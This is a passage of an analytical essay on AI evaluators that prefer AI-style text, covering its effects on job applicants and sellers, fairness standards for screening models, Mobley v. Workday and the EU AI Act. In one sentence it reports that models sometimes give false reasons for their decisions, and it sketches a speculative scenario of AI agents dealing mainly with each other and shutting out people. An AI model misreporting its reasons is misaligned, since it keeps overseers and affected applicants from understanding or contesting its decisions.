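A foolish hiring rule doesn't obviously wrong the people it excludes. An employer who only interviews applicants whose letters mention a pet is mostly hurting himself, and it would be odd if applicants had a right to make him pursue his own profits efficiently. He might have broken a promise if he had advertised other criteria, and he would be doing something much worse if he used the rule as a cover for excluding a race, but the rule's foolishness wouldn't be what made either of these wrong.

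This can change when many employers use the same evaluator. Suppose ten employers use ten unrelated evaluators, each of which wrongly rejects a fifth of good applicants. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If the employers share one evaluator and receive the same résumé, the chance is one in five. Good applicants get two wrongful rejections on average in both cases, but the shared evaluator leaves a fifth of them with no other employer to try.

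Shutting someone out of a whole field of work is serious enough to need a justification, and a preference for AI style doesn't justify it if the preference doesn't predict how well they would do the job. Even an accurate preference might not justify it if it only makes each employer's search a little cheaper. On this argument, variety among evaluators matters more than removing every arbitrary rule, because different evaluators make mistakes about different people. Buying evaluators from different companies may not be enough to get that variety, since all five models in Żatuchin's reanalysis preferred products with descriptions written by GPT-4.

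### Are people who write without AI a group?

Laurito and colleagues describe the bias as discrimination against humans as a class. In hiring, however, the successful applicant is human too. The bias there favors applicants who use AI help over those who don't, and it isn't obvious that people who don't use AI help are the kind of group to which the concept of discrimination applies.

Philosophers disagree about which traits qualify. On the widest view, any trait qualifies, even having been born in a pink hospital. Many require the trait to be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people treat each other across many parts of life. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives toenail length as a trait that typically fails this test, and notes that Eidelson has challenged the requirement. A narrower view counts only traits that define disadvantaged groups.

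Writing without AI doesn't seem to meet either of the stricter tests yet. Those who do it include successful novelists and retired judges as well as people who can't afford a subscription. But if the same preference came to influence interviews, sales, university places and publications, whether someone used a chatbot would affect how institutions treated them almost everywhere. The preference could then make writing without AI a socially salient trait.

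Most people could use a chatbot if they wanted to. This weakens the complaint of unfairness but doesn't defeat it, since people can change their religion or marital status and still be discriminated against on those grounds. The objection is strongest against someone who could easily switch and wouldn't much mind. It is weaker against a woman who shares one phone with her family, someone whose first language chatbots handle badly, or a blind applicant whose screen reader doesn't work with the tool.

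Someone who objects to AI on grounds of conscience is in a different position, because she may be able to use it. Moreau considers a Muslim employee whose boss schedules her to work at the times when she must pray. Making her choose between her job and her religion arguably fails to respect her as someone capable of running her own life. A person who believes that a letter she signs must be in her own words could make a similar complaint about a hiring model that prefers AI-style text. Her complaint is stronger the more central the belief is to her life, and someone who merely finds chatbots irritating can't make it.

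A preference for AI style could also be unfair because it mainly disadvantages poor people or second-language speakers, even if non-users don't count as a group themselves. Duke Power's diploma rule similarly fell mainly on Black employees. Philosophers call this indirect discrimination, and it resembles what economists call systemic discrimination. On the prevailing view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the extra burden must be connected to past direct discrimination against the group. On a rival view, it is enough that the group is among the worst off. Either way, someone would have to find out who goes without AI help.

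### The gate tax

Laurito and colleagues base their gate tax argument on a modest forecast that companies and institutions will use AI assistants to sort large numbers of pitches, and that the assistants will favour pitches written with the help of the best models. Anyone who wants equal treatment would then need that help. Some people lack the money, contacts or know-how to get it, so the gap between people with and without good technology would grow. If the preference also reflects older biases of class or race, the people who face the strongest bias may have the least access to that help.

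People who do pay have a complaint too. If 500 people apply for ten interviews and each spends $20 on a chatbot subscription, they spend $10,000 between them. There are still only ten interviews, so everyone's chances are the same as if nobody had paid. If the model's preference for the polished style is simply an error, the employer has also learned nothing about the applicants. Yet nobody can safely stop paying, because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind. Laurito and colleagues call this a direct harm to those who pay and an irrational distortion for the economy.

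The argument depends on the preference being an error. If polishing makes a résumé easier to understand, part of the $10,000 buys something useful. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that AI could widen the divide even without bias, because good writing help is an advantage. The gate tax is only the part of the cost that comes from the evaluator's mistake or misplaced taste.

It isn't clear how much money that part amounts to. The résumé experiments suggest that almost any capable model brings most of the benefit, so a free chatbot might be enough. But GPT-4's product descriptions won much more often than GPT-3.5's. If each new model's writing beats the last one's, people may have to keep upgrading to stay competitive. Even a free tool takes time to use, and it doesn't help someone who objects to using it.

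Laurito and colleagues' second scenario is more speculative. AI agents, or businesses built closely around their own private models, trade as independent participants in the economy and keep the best text generation for themselves. Because they favour pitches in that style, they increasingly deal with each other, and people who work without such systems lose customers and jobs. These losses could compound. People with less income have less capital to invest, and they drop out of the networks where the agents do business. Eventually their offers may really be worse, which would make the agents' low ratings of them accurate.

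In that scenario people couldn't pay the tax, because nobody would be selling what they needed. "Humans" would also be a better name for the excluded group, and the complaint would look much more like Moreau's subordination. But somebody would presumably own the agents and take the profits, so part of the conflict would still be between people who own such systems and people who don't.

### Two replies

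Defenders of AI help can point to a nurse who trained abroad and writes hesitant English. Before chatbots, she lost out to native speakers or paid someone to correct her application. Now a cheap tool makes her prose as smooth as theirs. If applicants can get through screening with a few minutes of chatbot help instead of years of language study, the competition may be fairer than it has ever been.

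This is a good argument for letting applicants use the tool, but it doesn't justify rewarding them for it. An evaluator that ignored awkward grammar would help the nurse whether or not she used a chatbot. If it instead scored only clarity, she would benefit from the chatbot's corrections, but AI style would have no advantage over equally clear human prose. The argument is stronger if evaluators do penalise second-language English and can't be fixed soon, because the chatbot is then her best available protection.

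The other reply is that skill with AI is a qualification. Many jobs involve working with chatbots, and an employer may reasonably want people who are good at it. But a polished résumé is poor evidence of this skill, since producing one can take a single click. A plain résumé isn't much evidence against it either, because an expert user may prefer to describe her career herself. The screening model would also need information showing that the job calls for the skill, which the prompt that Xu and colleagues used didn't provide. An employer who wants this skill could test for it by giving applicants a short task to do with a chatbot.

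### Four cases

Four cases test these accounts against each other: an essay prize, a product listing, a résumé for a writing job and a résumé for a nursing job. In each, a person who attended an unjustly underfunded school writes plainly and without AI, and loses to a rival whose writing is more polished. The machine evaluator gives AI style more weight than its link with quality justifies.

Two accounts of what wrongs the writer give similar results across the cases, while the others vary more. On the first, the writer is disrespected if the people running the screening knew about the flaw or didn't care enough to look for it. On the second, the unequal standard doesn't send a demeaning message unless the model is reacting to something like dialect.

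| Ground of complaint | Essay prize | Product listing | Writing post | Nursing post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Usually small | Large for a small seller | Large | Large |
| Deliberative freedom | Arguable | Weak | Arguable | Strong |
| Basic good | No | If selling is her living | If most employers share the gate | If most employers share the gate |
| Compounded injustice | Some weight | Some weight | Some weight | Great weight |
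| Shut out everywhere | If contests share a model | If shopping agents share a model | If employers share a model | If employers share a model |

In an essay prize, the judge is supposed to assess the prose, so it is hard to say what counts as giving style too much weight. Human judges have favourite styles too, and a writer who enters a contest accepts that. If the organisers promised to reward original human work, they wrong the writer mainly by breaking that promise. Moreau's account gives the writer a slightly stronger complaint, because writing in one's own way may matter more to an essayist than to any job applicant. But the prize is much like the Canadian hockey case, as long as other contests have other judges.

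Shoppers normally owe sellers no explanation, and someone who buys a kettle because of the description in its product listing has hardly wronged the maker of a better one. Hellman's requirement of power explains why this might change when an agent buys for millions of shoppers. A single shopper has little power over a seller, but such an agent may decide whether the seller stays in business. The harm then depends on who the seller is. A potter who lives on her online sales could lose her income, whereas a large retailer would just have its listings rewritten. Shoppers also lose if they get worse kettles, but through bad service rather than discrimination against them.

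For the writing post, the employer has good reason to care about prose, and Aliyah's poor schooling may have left her without a skill the job needs. Hellman would still count that injustice as a reason to hesitate, though the needs of the job could outweigh it. But the rival's polished résumé may show only what a chatbot can do, while Aliyah's is a real sample of her writing. If so, an evaluator that prefers the rival's prose is favoring the less informative sample. The preference is easier to defend if the job is to edit a chatbot's drafts, but a short editing test would be fairer to both applicants.

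The accounts come closest to agreeing about the nursing post. Nurses have to write clear notes, but a promotional summary is little evidence of that skill and no evidence of how well someone looks after patients. The applicant may lose her livelihood over a false assumption about plain writers, and nothing about the job justifies adding to the disadvantage from her schooling. If several hospitals use the same model, she may have nowhere else to apply.

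The accounts no longer agree if she gets a better job at another hospital the next day. A harm account that considers her life overall then gives little reason to object. On Eidelson's account, the first hospital still disrespected her if it knew its model was faulty. On Moreau's, she may still have had to treat her way of writing as a disadvantage.

It also breaks down if the model is right that applicants with AI-style résumés make slightly better nurses. The preference would then no longer count as discrimination under Laurito and colleagues' narrow definition, and applicants would no longer be spending money on polish because of an error. On the harm account, we would have to weigh the benefit to patients against the loss to the applicant. Eidelson's objection to patterned inequality still applies if most of the excluded nurses come from one disadvantaged group. Hellman's objection still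 applies to this applicant whatever group she belongs to, but a hospital could reasonably answer that patients' safety outweighs it.

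## Standards proposed for AI gatekeepers, and what the law covers

An employer who wants to be fair to people who write without AI needs a standard for testing a screening model before using it to reject applicants. Researchers who study AI-style text have proposed or adapted some standards, and others come from personnel testing, statistics and law.

| Standard | Origin | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
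| Relevance to the task | Borrowed from personnel testing | Later job performance, or an analysis of the job's tasks |
| Same verdict when only the author changes | Adapted to AI-style text from tests for race and gender bias | Paired texts |
| Equal treatment of equally good texts | Adapted to AI-style text from machine learning | Texts and a judgement of which deserve to pass |
| Equal accuracy for human and AI-style text | Borrowed from risk scoring | Outcomes for people with each style |
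| No more preference than competent people show | Proposed for AI-style text | Human judges who don't know the authors |
| Variety among gatekeepers | Borrowed from research on shared algorithms | Several gatekeepers' verdicts on the same applicants |
| Notice, explanation and appeal | Mostly borrowed from data-protection law | The employer's notices and appeal records |

### Relevance to the task

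Psychologists who design personnel tests call a test valid for a job when its scores reflect something the job requires. An employer can show this by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance, or by showing that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. US federal guidelines have accepted both kinds of evidence since 1978.

The screening prompt that Xu and colleagues used would do badly by this standard, since it never names the job. But even a model that passes a validity study may favour AI style. Suppose a model's score is the applicant's quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 10. Half the applicants write in AI style and get five extra points for it, though they are no better than the rest. This bonus lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.70, a change that a validity study would hardly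 detect. Yet a cutoff that admits 5 percent of human-style applicants would admit about 10 percent of AI-style ones.

To catch this, the employer would have to test separately whether AI style predicts performance among applicants who are otherwise alike.

### The same verdict when only the author changes

Kusner and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The equivalent for an AI gatekeeper is that texts with the same content should get the same verdict, regardless of author. A paired-text experiment checks this. Xu and colleagues suggest that outside auditors measure self-preference when they assess hiring systems.

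That measure compares human text with text from the evaluator's own model. Models seem to favour AI-style text in general, with at most a slight extra preference for their own, so an audit should also include applications written with other chatbots.

Hiding who wrote each application might let an employer claim to meet the standard without removing the bias. Laurito and colleagues' prompts didn't say who wrote the product listings, yet the models still strongly favoured the AI-written ones. The standard therefore has to cover style, and someone has to decide which features count as style and which, such as clarity, count as content.

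A model that picked applicants at random would pass this test, so the employer also has to check that its model distinguishes good applicants from bad ones.

### Equal treatment of equally good texts

This is the equal-opportunity standard that Xu and colleagues applied to résumés. Its name comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016).

An auditor first has to find out which texts deserve to pass. If those are the texts written by people who would do the job well, the auditor needs job performance records, which employers don't have for applicants they rejected.

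The standard also doesn't cover weak applicants. Suppose 100 people apply with AI help and 100 without, and each group has 20 good applicants. The gate passes 15 of the good ones from each group, which meets the standard. It also passes 30 weak applicants who used AI and only five who didn't. The AI users get 45 interviews and the others get 20. Hardt and colleagues' stricter version, equalised odds, would rule this out because it also requires equal pass rates among weak applicants.

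### Equal accuracy for human and AI-style text

A score is calibrated if it means the same thing for everyone who receives it. If a calibrated model gives a group of applicants a 60 percent chance of being suitable, 60 percent of them should turn out to be suitable, whether their applications are AI-style or human-style. Researchers have debated this standard mostly when discussing the scores that some American courts use to predict reoffending.

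Calibration can conflict with equal opportunity when one group is better on average. In an invented example, a model marks some applicants as promising.

| | AI-style | Human-style |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who are suitable | 40% | 20% |
| Applicants marked promising | 60% | 20% |
| Suitable among those marked promising | 60% | 60% |
| Suitable among the rest | 10% | 10% |
| Suitable applicants marked promising | 90% | 60% |

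The mark is equally accurate for both groups, but a suitable applicant has a 90 percent chance of getting it with an AI-style application and a 60 percent chance with a human-style one. If human-style applicants were better on average, suitable AI-style applicants would be at a disadvantage instead.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict entirely. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibrated scores can't also give suitable people the same average score in both groups and do the same for unsuitable people. The only exceptions are when both groups have the same share of suitable people or the scores predict perfectly.

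A calibrated model can also make very crude judgements. A model that gave every AI-style applicant in the example a 40 percent chance and every human-style applicant a 20 percent chance would be calibrated. If the bar were 30 percent, it would reject everyone who wrote without AI.

### No more preference than competent people show

If Laurito and colleagues' comparison with human readers became a standard, a model would be allowed to favour AI-style text no more than competent people do when they don't know who wrote it.

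The research assistants were enough for a preliminary test, but an employer would need a lot of time from experienced recruiters. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between the recruiters' preference and the model's, the employer would need about 1,600 independent judgements from the recruiters and as many from the model.

A standard that compares the model's judgments with recruiters' misses any bias found in both, such as one against second-language English, and it becomes stricter if recruiters grow tired of chatbot prose. The comparison is probably more useful as a warning sign. An employer whose model scores AI-style text much higher than its recruiters do should find out why.

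### Variety among gatekeepers

When many employers use the same evaluator, it can reject the same good applicants at every one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can also hurt the employers, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Suppose two employers each hire one person, in random order, from three applicants who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to them. Evaluators usually rank the three correctly, but when they make a mistake they put the best applicant last. Each employer has its own recruiter, who makes this mistake 25 percent of the time, independently of the other recruiter. Either employer can instead use a model that makes it 8 percent of the time, but both would be using the same model.

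| | Average value of A's hire | Average value of B's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their recruiters | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Only A uses the model | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Both use the model | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Each employer does better with the model, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They then do slightly worse than when both used recruiters, because neither hires the best applicant if the shared model overlooks her. With separate recruiters, one employer often hired her when the other's recruiter had overlooked her.

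An auditor could check for variety by sending the same applications to several gatekeepers and counting how many are rejected by all of them. But a single employer can't meet this standard alone, and may not know which gatekeepers its competitors use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday, an American company that sells recruiting software, says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Workday also says each customer decides which AI features to turn on and how to configure them, so the number of customers alone doesn't show how similar their decisions are.

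Variety also doesn't make any single gate fair. Ten employers with ten different foolish rules would meet the standard.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators could require organisations to disclose whether they use AI to screen résumés and how they keep the screening fair. Rights to an explanation and an appeal are older and come from other areas of law. An inspector can check all of these fairly easily by reading an employer's notices and appeal records.

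Notices and explanations may do little for someone who writes without AI. If she is notified that a model will read her résumé, she still won't know that it favours AI style. If she suspects it, she may run the résumé through a chatbot to be safe, so notices could lead more applicants to use AI just to get past the screening. An explanation might cite her skills and experience even if her wording decided the result, since models sometimes give false reasons for their choices, as they did in the experiment with literary styles.

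An appeal could help if the person who reviews it reads the application without seeing the model's score. But appeals only help applicants who file them, and few would guess that their prose was the problem. An employer would learn more from having people reread a random sample of the rejected applications than from appeals.

### When clarity matters for the post

The standards can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a company is hiring someone to write instruction manuals, so clear prose is relevant. Ana's own summary rates 6 out of 10 for clarity, and a chatbot raises it to 8. Ben and Cara have no chatbot, and their summaries rate 7 and 3.

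If the gate has to treat Ana's draft and the chatbot's revision of it alike, it can't give any weight to clarity, because clarity is what the chatbot changed. But then it also can't distinguish Ben from Cara, and the difference between them matters for the job. If the gate rewards clarity, it can distinguish Ben from Cara, but it ranks Ana above Ben, even though Ben writes better than she does without help.

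Judging texts by their relevance to the task supports rewarding clarity. Treating equally good texts equally also lets Ana win, since her summary is the clearest, and competent recruiters would probably pick it too. Requiring the same verdict whoever the author is would forbid choosing her summary.

How well the summaries predict job performance depends on how the person will work once hired. If the company doesn't allow chatbots for its manuals, Ana's 8 is misleading and Ben looks like the better choice. If it gives every writer a chatbot, Ana's revised summary fairly represents her future work, but Ben's underrates him because he would have the tool too. In both cases, Ana ranks ahead of Ben because she has a chatbot at home, which won't matter in the job.

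The company could give all three the same writing task under the conditions of the job. With 500 applicants, it might only be able to do this for a shortlist, and it would still need some kind of gate to choose the shortlist.

### American discrimination law

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal laws cover disability and age from 40 upwards. None of these laws protects applicants based on whether they use AI. An employer could openly prefer résumés written by ChatGPT without breaking these laws, as long as the preference didn't disadvantage a protected group.

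A rejected applicant would therefore have to connect her writing to a trait listed in the law. If the model penalises second-language English, she could argue that it discriminates based on national origin. An older applicant could try to show that people over 40 use chatbots less. A blind applicant who can't use the tool could bring a disability claim.

If the employer didn't intend to disadvantage the group, such a claim would usually rely on the disparate-impact rule, which comes from the Duke Power case. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the applicant must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. Under Title VII, the employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.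 The applicant can still win if a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer as well. In age cases the employer has an easier defence, because a reasonable factor other than age is enough.

Looking only at protected groups can hide much of a style preference. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a selection method is suspect if one group's pass rate is below 80 percent of another's. Take the earlier gate, which passed 10 percent of AI-style applicants and 5 percent of equally good human-style ones. If 60 percent of younger applicants and 30 percent of older ones use AI, the pass rates are 8 percent for the younger group and 6.5 percent for the older. The second figure is 81 percent of the first, so the gate narrowly satisfies the rule, although an applicant who writes without AI has only half an AI user's chance. (Courts don't treat the rule as decisive, and a large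 enough sample would make the difference statistically significant.)

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order didn't change the statutes or court precedents, so applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws. The commission had earlier backed the plaintiff in the best-known lawsuit over AI hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

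### Mobley v. Workday

That plaintiff is Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in February 2023. According to HR Dive (2026), a publication for human-resources staff, he alleged that companies using Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them. Other applicants later joined him, with claims about age, race and disability.

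In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday objected that its customers use the tools in different ways. The court replied that, according to the plaintiffs, the same system had made all the applicants "compete on unequal footing", regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

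That reasoning would suit a claim about AI style, since a paired-text experiment measures whether applicants compete on an unequal footing. Linking the bias to a protected trait would be harder, as the disability claim in the same case illustrates. In March 2026, Lin dismissed that claim because the plaintiffs hadn't explained how the software would disadvantage a cancer survivor with asthma. They then argued that the tools took account of employment gaps and patterns of medical leave that often accompany such conditions. In June she let the claim proceed, HR Dive reports, along with claims under California law, but dismissed a claim of race-based disparate impact. Someone suing over AI style would similarly need to explain how, for example, the model marks down the prose of people who learned English late.

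Lin also ruled in March that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, though two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse class status for the wider case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of these people. It also says that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the available data doesn't include it. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet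 decided whether the software discriminated.

Missing data would be less of an obstacle to showing a style preference. Employers rarely record who used a chatbot, but they keep the applications. An expert with access to the model could rewrite a sample of them and see whether the scores changed. The expert would still need data on age, disability or national origin to show that the preference disadvantaged a protected group.

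### State and city rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it, to publish a summary of the results and to tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a preference for AI style would show up only if it widened a gap between those groups. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day. The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025.

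Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, but the applicant's claim must still involve a protected trait. A claim must also involve a protected trait in Illinois, where employers must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and may not use it in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's rules on automated hiring systems likewise concern protected groups.

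### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It treats systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, it also treats systems that determine admission to schools and universities as high-risk.

A system can still be high-risk when a human is involved in the decision. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it. The tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Another of the Commission's high-risk examples, which is close to a machine evaluator of prose, scores applicants' written or spoken answers on "linguistic and substantive criteria", and the ranking decides who gets an interview.

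By contrast, a tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a job is outside the hiring category because the candidate, not the employer, controls it. That makes sense for each tool separately, but AI-for-AI preference arises when one tool evaluates what another has written, and the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to test the two together.

Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to manage the risks those systems pose, check the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers and universities that use the systems will have to tell applicants about them and assign competent people to oversee them. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role.

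The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) moves the date for hiring and education systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a screening model in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably won't have much effect before the classification rules apply. In the meantime, EU data-protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machines and often gives people a right to human review.

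The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that the rules could also apply to employers outside the EU, such as a US or British company that uses an AI tool to assess candidates based in the EU.

The Omnibus also makes it easier for companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to detect and correct bias. A company would have a clearer legal basis for testing whether its model's preference for AI-style text disadvantages an ethnic minority. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the change doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

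An applicant might have a better argument under EU fundamental rights law than under American law. The EU Charter's ban on discrimination lists language, social origin and property among its grounds, and "such as" leaves the list open. A lawyer could therefore argue that a supplier checking for biases that affect fundamental rights should check whether its system favours people with better writing tools. But the EU's employment directives cover fewer traits, and a court might not accept the argument.

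None of these American or European rules specifically addresses a preference based on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Xu and colleagues also conclude that existing audits and regulations don't directly address self-preference. The law offers even less protection outside hiring and education. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a platform that ranks self-employed service providers, so a plumber who writes a plain profile may get some protection from the AI Act. The high-risk list doesn't cover a shopping agent that chooses between kettles or a model that reviews scientific papers.
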